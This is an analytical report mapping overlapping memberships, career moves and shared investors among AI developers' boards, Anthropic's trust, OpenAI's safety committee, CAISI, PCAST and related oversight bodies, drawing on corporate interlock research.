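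The counts leave out two larger bodies. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI with 40 seats, and the European Union has one with up to 60, which can formally alert the European Commission to risks from a general-purpose model. If both panels filled all their seats at random from the same 1,000 qualified scientists, they would share 2.4 members on average, so a few shared members would need no special explanation. A scientist who sat on one of the panels and on a developer's board would be worth reporting even if chance could explain the overlap.

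### OpenAI's shared directors

In June 2026, OpenAI's *Our structure* listed eight Foundation directors. Seven were also voting members of the Group's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who chairs the SSC, attends the Group's meetings as an observer.

In July, the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY, would join both boards. In September, the Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, to its board and to the SSC. Like Kolter, he is a non-voting observer on the Group's board.

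| 2026 | Foundation directors | Of whom vote on the Group's board | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| July | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| September | 11 | 9 | 82% |

OpenAI had said that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board within a year of the October 2025 reorganisation. Christiano's appointment shortly before that deadline seems to fulfil the promise, although the announcement doesn't say so. Because he was new, no existing director had to give up a vote on the Group's board. The number of directors on both boards rose from seven to nine, although the promise seemed to imply a fall.

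OpenAI says it put the Foundation's directors on the Group's board partly "to avoid fragmented governance". Because the overlap is deliberate, testing whether it arose by chance would be pointless, but it is still useful to see where the shared directors sit.

Most members of the SSC also vote on the board of the company whose releases they can halt. When OpenAI reorganised the committee in September 2024, it named Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. O'Brien (2025) also counted four members in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, and Christiano has since joined as the fifth. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are directors of the Group, so Christiano's arrival reduced the share of members with a vote on its board from three-quarters to three-fifths.

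Seligman is the least certain name on that list. Inside Philanthropy confirms D'Angelo's seat and O'Brien confirms Nakasone's, but the evidence for Seligman dates from 2024. A mistake about her would probably not change the count, because under the structure OpenAI announced in October 2025, every Foundation director except Kolter also served on the Group's board. Anyone who had replaced her by the time O'Brien wrote would have had a vote there too.

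The six directors who are not on the SSC hold a majority on both boards, with six of the 11 votes at the Foundation and six of the nine at the Group. They are Bret Taylor (who chairs both boards), Sam Altman (the chief executive), Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince.

In June, four of the Foundation's eight directors sat on the SSC. Assuming neither director appointed in July joined the committee, those appointments left its members in the minority, and Christiano's arrival did not restore the even split. Nothing suggests that the six directors outside the committee vote as a bloc. But if they ever disagreed with the SSC's members about a release, the SSC's members would need at least one of their votes to win a board vote. OpenAI announced the appointments separately, and none of the announcements mentions this balance.

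OpenAI originally put Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman on the SSC and added Nakasone a few weeks later (OpenAI, 2024). Altman left the same year. A roster that ignored dates and combined all members since 2024 would wrongly place Altman, the chief executive, on the committee that can stop OpenAI's releases.

It is harder to tell whether these overlaps have affected the committee's decisions. Kolter told O'Brien that the SSC could ask the company to delay a release until it had taken certain precautions, but declined to say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy nonprofit Encode, thought much would depend on whether the committee could hire its own staff. Five part-time members who rely on the company's employees for analysis may be less independent than their other seats suggest, and a membership roster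 wouldn't show this reliance because it doesn't list staff.

### Anthropic's separate bodies

Anthropic's board and its trust have no members in common. According to loops, the six directors in October were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Narasimhan. Kahn names the four trustees as Neil Buddy Shah (who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative), Richard Fontaine (who runs the Center for a New American Security), Ben Bernanke and Christopher Stubbs.

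A projection of the 11 bodies would therefore show the LTBT and Anthropic's board as two isolated points, while the thickest line would join OpenAI's two boards. Yet the OpenAI Foundation and the LTBT can each choose a majority of a developer's directors. The map shows them differently because the Foundation mostly chooses its own members, while the LTBT chooses outsiders. To avoid making the LTBT look powerless, an analyst can draw the power to appoint directors as arrows, separate from the lines for shared members. One arrow would run from the Foundation to the Group and another from the LTBT to Anthropic's board.

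The trustees' main jobs are also outside the AI industry. Anthropic pointed to Fontaine's experience in national security when it announced his appointment, and introduced Bernanke as a former head of the Federal Reserve and a fellow of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. People from such different fields are less likely to serve together on other AI bodies, which may explain the lack of interlocks just as well as a policy of independence would.

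Stubbs's membership of JASON is the only confirmed link between the LTBT and a group that advises the US government. The main count excludes this link because JASON doesn't supervise AI developers. Adding JASON to the map would give the LTBT at least one interlock, so it would no longer be isolated.

His university posts raise a similar question about where to draw the boundary. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that he had been senior adviser on generative AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and had helped the faculty get access to leading models, including Claude. The dean announced that he was leaving the job on 1 October, less than three weeks before Anthropic named him a trustee. He remains on the faculty's committee on generative AI.

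Stubbs's advisory job ended before he joined the trust, so it creates no interlock. His committee seat overlaps with his trusteeship, but the committee oversees how one customer uses AI, not how a developer behaves. A map limited to oversight bodies rightly leaves it out, although a list of his outside interests should include it.

### One person between OpenAI and CAISI

Christiano was a senior technical adviser at CAISI when he joined OpenAI's board and safety committee, and he kept the government post. He holds positions at four bodies in the table: the Foundation's board, the SSC, the Group's board (as an observer), and CAISI. By the formula for links, these positions create six. Three are between OpenAI bodies, and other directors also create them. The other three connect CAISI to OpenAI's three bodies, and nobody else in the rosters creates those.

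Removing one person at a time shows how unusual this is. If Christiano left, three pairs of bodies would no longer share a member, and no known interlock would remain between a developer and a public testing agency. If any other OpenAI director left, no pair would lose its link. If Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, left PCAST, the council would lose its link to Alphabet's board.

The choice of which seats to count affects the picture even more.

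| Seats counted | Shared by Foundation and Group | Shared by SSC and Group | Pairs linking CAISI to OpenAI | Pairs linking PCAST to a developer | All linked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seats | 11 people | 5 people | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| No observers | 9 people | 3 people | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| No observers or advisers | 9 people | 3 people | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All seats, without Christiano | 10 people | 4 people | 0 | 2 | 4 |

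If only people with binding votes count, the map has just two connections, both inside OpenAI. PCAST drops out because the whole council is advisory. Removing Christiano's advisory post at CAISI but keeping PCAST's members gives four linked pairs, the same number as without Christiano. Each count is correct under its own rules, but a headline such as "government tester tied to OpenAI's safety committee" depends on one advisory seat.

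Christiano's role at CAISI is also narrower than its title implies, because he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, according to a note at the end of the Foundation's announcement. The rosters are evidence of contact between the two bodies, but they don't show that test results pass from one to the other, and the recusal is meant to prevent that.

The OpenAI Foundation's own page is the source for both Christiano's SSC seat and his CAISI post, so an analyst should ask CAISI to confirm the post and its terms. One appointment also can't show whether the two institutions wanted a connection. If Christiano left CAISI and either OpenAI soon recruited another CAISI adviser or CAISI hired another SSC member, that would be better evidence that they did.

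### From the 2024 Homeland Security board to PCAST

Three of the 13 people the White House named to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) in March sit on the boards of AI developers. Mark Zuckerberg chairs Meta's board, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has been a Meta director since 2008, and Sergey Brin is a director of Alphabet. The White House listed the members by name only, so readers have to consult Meta's proxy statements to learn that Zuckerberg and Andreessen already serve together on its board.

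Safra Catz and Larry Ellison both come from another company, Oracle, so at least four of the council's 13 members served alongside another leader of their own company. If members who also meet elsewhere influence each other more, as in the model of divided boards described earlier, these pairs could matter in a group this small.

Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft was on the list. All three had seats on the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up in 2024 to advise on AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and telecommunications. Federal News Network's *DHS fills out AI safety board with big tech execs* lists the board's 22 members. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, but nobody from Meta.

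The two panels also differed in their other members. The 2024 board had 13 company heads, three public officials, one university researcher, and five people from civil rights groups, research institutes and other nonprofits. Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* found that all of PCAST's new members were technology executives except John Martinis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

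| Panel | Members, excluding chairs | From companies | From universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAST, first Trump term | 13 | 6 (46%) | 7 (54%) |
| PCAST under Biden | 28 | Up to 9 (32%), including officials | 19 (68%) |
| DHS board, 2024 | 22 | 13 (59%) | 1 (5%) |
| PCAST, March 2026 | 13 | 12 (92%) | 1 (8%) |

The 2024 board has a similar share of academics to the new PCAST. It differs in having eight members from nonprofits and government, who could speak for people affected by AI in a way that another chip company's chief executive probably wouldn't. Kenny Evans, a science policy specialist at Rice University, told Scientific American that PCAST's membership has historically followed the president's priorities, which in this case were AI, quantum technology and nuclear fusion. He added that Trump could still appoint up to 11 more people.

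Only two people, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD, served on both the DHS panel and PCAST. This isn't an interlock, because DHS ended the memberships of its advisory committees in January 2025, more than a year before the White House named PCAST's members. The count measures how many of the DHS panel's advisers were appointed again after the administration changed.

An overlap of two members is also unremarkable. If both panels had drawn at random from 200 eligible people, the probability of at least two shared members would have been 43 percent. With 500 eligible people it would have been 11 percent, and with 1,000 about 3 percent. Even the 3 percent figure makes the overlap look more surprising than it is, because governments don't fill such seats at random. Any administration that wanted advice from the main American designers of AI chips would probably have turned to Nvidia and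 AMD.

Counting organisations instead of people doubles the overlap, from two to four. Google's parent company had Pichai on the first panel and Brin, a co-founder, on the second. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had its director on each panel, Arati Prabhakar on the first and her successor Michael Kratsios, who co-chairs PCAST, on the second. The other two organisations with someone on both panels are Nvidia and AMD.

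The change from the DHS board to PCAST also left fewer indirect interlocks between rival developers, where directors of two companies sit together on a third board. In 2024, the DHS board shared members with the boards of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Alphabet, which created six indirect interlocks, one for each pair of companies. Ford's board linked Citigroup and J.P. Morgan Chase in much the same way. PCAST creates only one, between Alphabet and Meta.

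The four companies could still meet elsewhere. According to Federal News Network, they had set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for standards and safety practices, the year before. But OpenAI and Anthropic did lose a regular seat alongside federal officials.

One more appointment could reverse much of this. If Trump gave Altman one of PCAST's 11 open seats, Altman would link PCAST to both of OpenAI's boards. That would join what is now the group of PCAST, Meta and Alphabet to the group of OpenAI's three bodies and CAISI, connecting seven of the 11 bodies.

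Subcommittees do most of PCAST's work, and staff at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre, largely prepare its reports, so a council member does not necessarily write its advice. To trace Meta's influence, an analyst would need to know which subcommittees Zuckerberg and Andreessen joined and whether they attended.

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom named Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich to advise on an executive order about AI. *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that the proposals they would consider included placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. None of the four sits on another body in the table.

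Reich used to advise the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. In a roster without dates, that former job would look like a current interlock between California's panel and CAISI. The panel would then also seem connected, through Christiano, to OpenAI's safety committee.

### Links just outside the map

Kolter may have a second link that matters as much as Christiano's. He co-founded Gray Swan and has served as its chief technical adviser. The company tests AI models and publishes results on several developers' systems, including OpenAI's. OpenAI doesn't mention Gray Swan in its list of directors. The link should stay out of the main count until Gray Swan or Kolter confirms that he still had a role there in late 2026.

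If he still has a role at Gray Swan, the company would be linked to the Foundation's board, the SSC and, through his observer seat, the Group's board. Adding it to the map would raise the number of linked pairs from seven to ten. He would also be chairing the committee that judges OpenAI's models while belonging to a firm that tests them. Even if he has left, he may own shares in the company, which he co-founded, and a membership list wouldn't show that.

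Anthropic is also indirectly linked to PCAST through Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a nuclear fusion company. When Anthropic appointed Liddell to its board, it said that he was also a director of Commonwealth. Commonwealth's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, is one of PCAST's 13 members. Anthropic had nobody on the council, but Liddell, as a Commonwealth director, helps to supervise Mumgaard. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the White House's list of members mentions this indirect interlock.

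The link gives Liddell and Mumgaard a reason to meet, but their shared business is fusion. A claim that Anthropic had gained influence on PCAST would need evidence that the two men had discussed AI policy, or that Mumgaard had taken a position he was unlikely to reach otherwise.

Adding the fusion company just because it produces an interesting path would also be unfair to everyone else. Vince sits on the boards of a hospital and an arts centre and belongs to five other groups, including the Business Roundtable and an international advisory board of Singapore's central bank. Narasimhan has at least five outside affiliations. If the map included all of these, it would soon show more about which groups senior executives tend to join than about AI.

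A workable rule is to add an outside organisation only if two or more people from different bodies in the table help to run it. Commonwealth Fusion Systems qualifies because Liddell is a director and Mumgaard is its chief executive. The Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy membership organisation, does not qualify because Liddell is a director but Narasimhan is one of thousands of ordinary members. Both men also sit on the same Anthropic board. Applying the rule to everyone in the rosters requires collecting all their outside posts before deciding which links to draw.

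### How the map compares with other networks

Published network research on AI advisory bodies is scarce, so the best comparisons come from studies of companies and other government panels.

On one measure, the 11 AI oversight bodies are loosely connected. They have seven linked pairs, or an average of 1.3 interlocks per body, compared with an average of four per company in the S&P 1500 in 2016. The largest connected group contains four of the 11 bodies, or 36 percent, while the largest group in the S&P 1500 contained more than 80 percent of companies.

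By another measure, the network of AI oversight bodies is far more tightly connected than the corporate one. Its seven linked pairs are 13 percent of all possible pairs, while a company with four interlocks in an index of 1,500 is linked to only about 0.3 percent of the others. The two measures disagree because the networks differ in size, so neither shows that AI oversight is unusually close-knit or unusually open.

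Nobody in the AI rosters sits on the boards or committees of two different developers, whereas the members of Useem's inner circle each sat on several companies' boards. Christiano holds the most seats, with four, and three of them are at OpenAI. These lists give little support to the concern, raised in the classic studies, that a small group might carry a shared outlook from company to company. Most of the overlap is among people who hold several positions overseeing a single developer.

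The trade advisory committees are a closer parallel to PCAST. Company leaders hold 92 percent of PCAST's seats, close to the 84 percent that business held on the trade committees and far above the 18 percent that Karty found across all federal committees. The new council therefore resembles the committees where researchers have found the best evidence of capture. But the trade committees dealt with negotiations in which their members had direct commercial interests, while PCAST covers science and technology as a whole. The closest equivalent would be a PCAST recommendation on a specific rule for AI developers, which could be compared with what Meta and Alphabet had asked for before the council met.

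## Following people who move between developers, government and evaluators

A map of memberships on a single date shows only people who hold two posts at once. Someone who advises a government on AI rules, leaves, and joins a developer six months later never creates an interlock, even if they bring the same knowledge and contacts to the new job. An analyst has to trace careers over time to find such people.

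### Dating memberships and drawing yearly maps

The roster already has a joining and a leaving date for each membership. To trace careers, the analyst adds a column for the kind of body (developer, company oversight body, government or evaluator) and sorts each person's rows by joining date. The formula for the length of an interlock also measures the time between posts, which appears as a negative number. If someone leaves a government panel in June and joins a developer's trust the following January, the result is minus seven months.

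Each yearly map should show memberships on the same day of the year, since a map covering all of 2024 would show Paul Christiano as an LTBT trustee and a government official at once. He left the trust before taking the government job, but both happened in April, so a roster that records only months wouldn't show which came first. Where a source gives the order of two events but not the days, the roster should record the order.

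A series of yearly maps can show trends, such as the decline of the corporate inner circle that Chu and Davis traced. But it omits any membership that begins and ends between two maps, so the analyst also needs a list of people's moves between organizations.

### Three careers

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. Anthropic named him one of the trust's five founding trustees in 2023. In April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. He joined OpenAI's SSC in September 2026.

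Accounts of his latest government post differ. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports that he had left CAISI but still advised a safety office in the Commerce Department, while the OpenAI Foundation describes him as an adviser at CAISI. The roster should list his time as head of AI safety and his advisory post in separate rows, and mark the date he changed roles as unknown.

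Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, co-led the state's Frontier AI Working Group. The governor convened the group in September 2024, and it published its final report in June 2025. Cuéllar joined the LTBT in January 2026. At the time, Anthropic (2026) said he planned to return to Stanford University in July to run two academic programmes. In August, he left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and relations with governments. The company said the trust would choose his successor in the usual way.

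Jason Matheny, chief executive of the research organisation RAND, was another founding trustee and left in December 2023. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman (2024) quotes Anthropic's explanation that Matheny wanted to "preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work. Stein-Perlman had inferred from an article that mentioned only Christiano's resignation that the other four founding trustees were still in place. He later corrected this, because Matheny had been gone for months.

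Here is what maps of three dates would have shown.

| Date | Christiano | Cuéllar | Matheny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2023 | LTBT | No oversight seat | LTBT |
| 1 October 2025 | CAISI | No oversight seat | No oversight seat |
| 1 December 2026 | SSC, both OpenAI boards (one as an observer), CAISI | No oversight seat | No oversight seat |

Cuéllar doesn't appear on any of them because the working group finished before October 2025 and his seven months as a trustee fell between the second and third dates. Yet within about 14 months he went from advising California on regulating frontier AI, to serving on a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, to running Anthropic's relations with governments.

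Christiano appears on all three maps, but a reader has to compare them to see how unusual his path was. He helped oversee Anthropic, then worked for the agency that tests its models, and now helps oversee Anthropic's main rival.

Matheny's case shows why the roster needs a column for why someone left. He is absent from the later maps, as if he had never been connected to the trust. But the stated reason for his departure suggests that he took a possible conflict of interest seriously enough to give up his seat.

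### Choosing a look-back window

A look-back window lets a map include recent posts as well as current ones. The analyst chooses a date and links two bodies if someone belongs to one on that date and has belonged to the other at any time within the window. A window of zero gives the ordinary map of interlocks. Links that depend on a former post aren't interlocks, so they should have a different line style, with an arrow from the earlier body to the later one.

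The table shows which posts each window would add for the three men on 1 December 2026.

| Window | Christiano | Cuéllar | Matheny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Nothing | LTBT | Nothing |
| 2 years | Nothing more | California working group | Nothing |
| 5 years | LTBT, ARC | Nothing more | LTBT |
| 6 years | OpenAI staff | Nothing more | Nothing more |

With a five-year window, two people would raise the number of linked pairs among the 11 bodies from seven to 12 and the largest connected group from four bodies to six. Christiano's former trusteeship would link the LTBT to CAISI and to OpenAI's two boards and safety committee. Rob Reich, whom the Commerce Department named a senior adviser to the institute on the same day as Christiano, would link CAISI to California's expert advisers. With a one-year window, none of the three men's former posts would add a pair.

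The right time window for counting a past post as a link depends on what the analyst thinks a person carries from one post to the next. Knowledge of an unreleased model may be out of date within a year, so a short window suits a study of confidential information. Friendships, shares and habits of thought can last much longer. If the question is whether someone obeyed a legal waiting period between jobs, the window should match that period.

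A round-number cutoff can exclude important cases. Chris Liddell was deputy White House chief of staff in President Trump's first term, which ended on 20 January 2021. Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment to its board on 13 February 2026, 24 days too late for a five-year window. A Chinese news report, 东方财富网's *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), counted at least two former Trump officials whom Anthropic had appointed that year, but a strict five-year rule would omit the one appointed to its board. It would also narrowly exclude Christiano's old job at OpenAI, which he left in early 2021, about five and a half years before he joined the company's safety committee.

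A long window also favours older organisations, which have had more time to accumulate former members. The LTBT and the US AI Safety Institute both date from 2023, so in late 2026 a five-year window covers only about three years of their history. It is best to choose the windows before looking at the results, report at least a short and a long one, and publish the gap between posts so readers can apply their own cut-off.

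### Counting moves from one kind of body to another

Once the dates are in order, the analyst can count moves in a table with origins as rows and destinations as columns. If ARC is counted as an evaluator, Christiano and Cuéllar made six moves between the four kinds of body. Matheny made none, because he left the trust but kept his main job.

| From | To developer staff | To company oversight body | To government | To evaluator |
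|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer staff | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Company oversight body | 1 | – | 1 | 0 |
| Government | 0 | 2 | – | 0 |
| Evaluator | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |

A move here means taking a new post, whether or not the person gives up the old one. Christiano's move to the SSC counts, although he kept a government post. A second table could cover only people who left their previous body, to separate them from those who added a role.

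These six moves can't show how common such careers are, because the people were chosen for their interesting histories. Lists of notable moves are useful for finding cases to investigate, but they have the same weakness because they don't count the officials who went elsewhere. In *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*, written for a campaign group, Beaty (2026) follows former officials into the AI industry. Financial News adds examples from both sides of the Atlantic, including Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI action plan and joined OpenAI in July 2026, and Matt Clifford, who left the chair of a British research funding agency for Anthropic in September.

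To calculate a rate, an analyst needs to start with everyone who held a particular post. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* did this with 27 former chief AI officers of US federal agencies, and found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirecting them. The same approach works for the LTBT, though only nine people have served as trustees and only five have left. Of those five, one went to government and one to Anthropic.

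The number of moves to and from an organisation also depends on how many people have worked there. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) maps moves by about 60 leading people among about 40 organisations in frontier AI. OpenAI was the origin or destination of more moves than any other organisation. But OpenAI is older than Anthropic and many other developers, so more people have had the chance to leave it. Dividing moves by the number of current and former senior staff would show whether people join and leave OpenAI at an unusual rate.

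### Broken ties as a natural experiment

Counting moves shows where people go, but not whether the bodies they connect wanted a connection. Sociologists have studied this using broken ties, which are interlocks that end when the shared member leaves or dies. If a director dies, the companies lose their link for a reason unrelated to their relationship. Companies that relied on the link would probably appoint another shared director, while a link that mattered mainly to the director would probably not be replaced.

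Palmer (*Interpreting Corporate Interlocks from Broken Ties*, 1983) compared two theories of interlocks by studying ones disrupted by events such as death and retirement. In the "interorganizational" view, companies create interlocks to manage their dealings with each other. In the "intraclass" view, interlocks connect members of a business class, and the companies are mainly where they meet. Palmer argued that many broad claims about economic power rested on an unstated assumption that most interlocks help particular companies coordinate.

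*Director Interlocks* (University of Oregon, 2010) summarizes research that found companies did not immediately recreate most of the interlocks they lost when a director died or retired. *Models of the significance of interlocking corporate directorates* (Koenig, Gogel and Sonquist, 1979) studied cases in which the death of an outside director, one who wasn't an executive of the company, ended an interlock among the largest American firms. It concluded that interlocks generally didn't show close connections between specific companies, but did connect some stable groups based in particular cities.

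These results are evidence against control and dependence as explanations for most company interlocks. They fit better with the idea that directors come from a shared social circle or collect seats for their own reasons. Some interlocks could still serve to coordinate companies. If companies restore a small share of broken ties, those may be the ones they rely on, and an average would obscure them.

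Some restorations will also happen by chance. Suppose bodies of five and 10 members share one person, who dies, and each then picks a replacement at random from a pool that originally had 200 eligible people. They will share a member again if either picks someone from the other body, or if both pick the same outsider. The probability is

1 − (186/195) × (185/190) ≈ 7%

The first fraction is the chance that the smaller body picks someone from outside both bodies, and the second is the chance that the larger body then picks none of the smaller body's five members. A restoration rate near 7 percent would therefore not be evidence that the bodies wanted the link.

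In 1986, the sociologists Linda Brewster Stearns and Mark Mizruchi objected that the earlier studies defined restoration too narrowly. A manufacturer that loses a director from one bank may appoint a director from another and so keep the financial contacts it wanted. Stearns and Mizruchi called this functional reconstitution, as opposed to direct reconstitution with the same organisation. On this view, a tie can serve an organisation even if the organisation doesn't care which partner provides it. Their research in this period drew on 22 large American industrial corporations, which they followed from 1956 to 1983.

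Who makes the appointment also matters. In *Director Reputation, CEO-Board Power, and the Dynamics of Board Interlocks*, Zajac and Westphal (1996) tracked 491 of the largest US corporations over seven years. They proposed that powerful chief executives prefer directors from passive boards, while powerful boards prefer directors with a record of monitoring managers. They judged whether a board had become more active using measures such as its share of outside directors and whether one person was both chief executive and chair. Their findings suggest that these preferences helped split directors into separate networks.

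A body may therefore fail to restore a lost tie, even a useful one, because power within it has shifted. For an AI oversight body, the analyst could check whether a departing member had pressed for stricter tests or delays, and whether the replacement had a similar record elsewhere. If a developer replaced a demanding overseer with a deferential one from the same organisation, the interlock would be restored but oversight would be much weaker.

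### Former officials on company boards

Research on former officials suggests that companies and investors value political connections. In *Do Politically Connected Boards Affect Firm Value?*, Eitan Goldman, Jörg Rocholl and Jongil So (2009) studied S&P 500 boards and found that share prices rose abnormally when a company announced the nomination of a politically connected director. After the Republicans won the 2000 presidential election, companies with Republican connections gained value and those with Democratic connections lost it.

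The election finding is more informative than the appointment finding. A price rise on appointment might reflect a director's general ability, but an election changes which directors have friends in office without changing their ability. Even so, share prices measure what investors expect, which may differ from what a director achieves.

Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) came closer to a broken-tie test in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*. They found that when a US senator left office, the revenue generated by lobbyists who had once worked for that senator fell by 24 percent. Because the lobbyists still had their expertise, much of what clients had paid for was apparently access to the senator.

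This suggests that a former official's contacts may lose value when colleagues leave, however long the look-back window is. The roster could record whether the people an official worked with are still in their jobs. Expertise in testing models doesn't depend on who runs an agency, so a hire who remains in demand after a change of administration is more likely to have been chosen for skill.

Ties don't always benefit a company, either. When Elaine Chao joined the US cabinet in 2001, she resigned from six corporate boards. The companies' shares rose an average of 3.8 percent more than expected over two days. Investors may have thought that a director with so many seats was too busy to do the job well. Losing a member can therefore benefit a body, although six companies and one director are limited evidence.

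### Can trustee vacancies be read the same way?

The LTBT has had enough turnover to make the broken-tie method tempting.

| Trustee | Left | Main organisation while a trustee | Reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny | December 2023 | RAND | To avoid possible conflicts |
| Christiano | April 2024 | ARC | Government job |
| Kanika Bahl | January 2026 | Evidence Action, a development nonprofit | End of term |
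| Zachary Robinson | January 2026 | Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit | End of term |
| Cuéllar | August 2026 | Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institution, until mid-2026 | Job at Anthropic |

The trust has since appointed Richard Fontaine, Cuéllar, Ben Bernanke and Christopher Stubbs. None came from an organisation that a departing trustee had led, so the trust has directly restored none of the five ties. But five cases are too few to show that such restorations are rare. If the true rate were 45 percent, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in five independent cases. Ruling out a rate above 10 percent with the same confidence would take about 30 cases without a restoration.

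A bigger problem is that none of the breaks was accidental. Matheny left because of his link to RAND, so replacing him with someone else from RAND would have recreated the problem he wanted to avoid. Christiano and Cuéllar left for new jobs. Bahl and Robinson finished their terms, which is closer to a retirement, but the trustees could have reappointed them. Both had already served more than two years, although their original terms were for one.

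It is also hard to tell who replaced whom. Judging by the announced appointments, at least one of the five seats has been empty since Matheny left. Cuéllar's departure left two vacancies, and Stubbs filled one. Nothing shows whether the trustees saw him as Cuéllar's successor or as filling the older vacancy.

Anthropic's descriptions of the trustees suggest functional reconstitution in national security but not in AI safety. Matheny ran a research organisation with a large national security programme, and Fontaine, who joined in June 2025, runs another and has worked at the National Security Council and the State Department. In 2023, Anthropic described the trustees' expertise as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. When Bernanke joined in July 2026, the list was "global health, national security, law, policy, and economics". Stein-Perlman had raised concerns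 about the loss of AI safety expertise in 2024, when the seats of Matheny and Christiano, whom he regarded as the trust's two AI safety experts, were both empty.

But the broader the category, the more likely a replacement is to appear by chance. If 30 of 200 eligible people had run or advised national security organisations, four random appointments would include at least one of them 48 percent of the time. The trust's explanation is better evidence than the match in background. Anthropic presented Fontaine's appointment as a response to the growing overlap between AI and national security, which suggests that the trustees wanted the expertise and may not have cared about a link to any particular organisation.

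The end of the Homeland Security board in January 2025 was closer to an accidental break. The government dismissed every member at once, for reasons unrelated to the developers' dealings with each other. PCAST restored none of the six indirect interlocks the board had created. But one decision broke all six, so they count as a single case, and the companies couldn't have restored them on PCAST themselves because the president chooses its members.

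## Tracing money and contracts between bodies that share no member

OpenAI and Anthropic no longer meet on a federal advisory panel, but they still share dozens of investors, which a membership roster would not show. Money can connect two bodies that have never shared a member, because one may own part of the other, buy from it, give it grants or pay some of its staff.

### Investors in both OpenAI and Anthropic

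OpenAI and Anthropic have no fewer than 95 investors in common, by a count from PitchBook data in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. They made up about 32 percent of Anthropic's roughly 300 investors and 41 percent of OpenAI's roughly 230. The Jaccard similarity of the two investor lists, which is the number of shared investors divided by the number of distinct investors, is 95/435, or 0.22. The similarity of the companies' boards is zero because they share no members.

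Venture capital firms used to avoid backing direct rivals because they saw it as a conflict of interest. AI developers have also treated shared investors as sensitive. Sound Ventures, which already had a stake in OpenAI, got permission from both companies' chief executives to invest in Anthropic. Clark reports in *Will OpenAI’s Investor Terms Hurt Anthropic—or Help It?* that OpenAI asked investors in a $6.6 billion funding round to stop backing four rivals, including Anthropic.

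An investor with shares in both companies loses less if one overtakes the other, so it might be more tolerant of a developer that slowed down for safety. The investor also gains if the whole industry grows, which might lead it to oppose regulation of either company. A count of shared investors can't show which effect is stronger, or whether the investors have any influence over the companies. When Facebook went public, the venture firm Accel owned 11.4 percent of it and had a partner on the board. Few of Anthropic's investors have a similar position, although Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital is a director. Miles and colleagues looked for people from the same investment firm on rival boards, which would miss investors without board seats.

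The count also gives a small stake the same weight as a large one. Siegler (2026), in *Big Tech's Anthropic Bonanza • Jensen's Path Back*, cites a Bloomberg report that Amazon and Google would together hold about 28 percent of Anthropic's stock after its listing. Some of that stock may carry no votes, because Anthropic has a non-voting Class N held mainly by "strategic business partners".

Investors without votes can still influence a company through the terms of a deal. Rijo reports from the exhibits to Anthropic's S-1 that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Such targets could make it more expensive for Anthropic to hold back a model, even with nobody from Google on its board. Rijo also reports that Dario Amodei votes shares belonging to two charities, so an analyst should record who owns a stake separately from who votes it.

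Funding announcements are the quickest source, but they name only some of the investors. A 2026 announcement on the website of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, names the six firms that led an Anthropic funding round and a selection of "significant" investors. Anthropic's stock market listing should help, because large investment managers in the United States must report their holdings of listed shares every quarter. The first reports to cover Anthropic are due in February 2027. The quarterly reports won't cover shares in OpenAI while it remains private.

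Pooled funds hide who else owns shares in AI developers. In 2024, Menlo Ventures gathered many small investors into a single $750 million vehicle to buy Anthropic shares, and Thrive Capital created a similar one for OpenAI. University endowments and charitable foundations also invest in venture funds, as The Information reported in *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go*. University researchers could therefore be evaluating a developer's models without knowing that their own endowment profits from the developer's shares.

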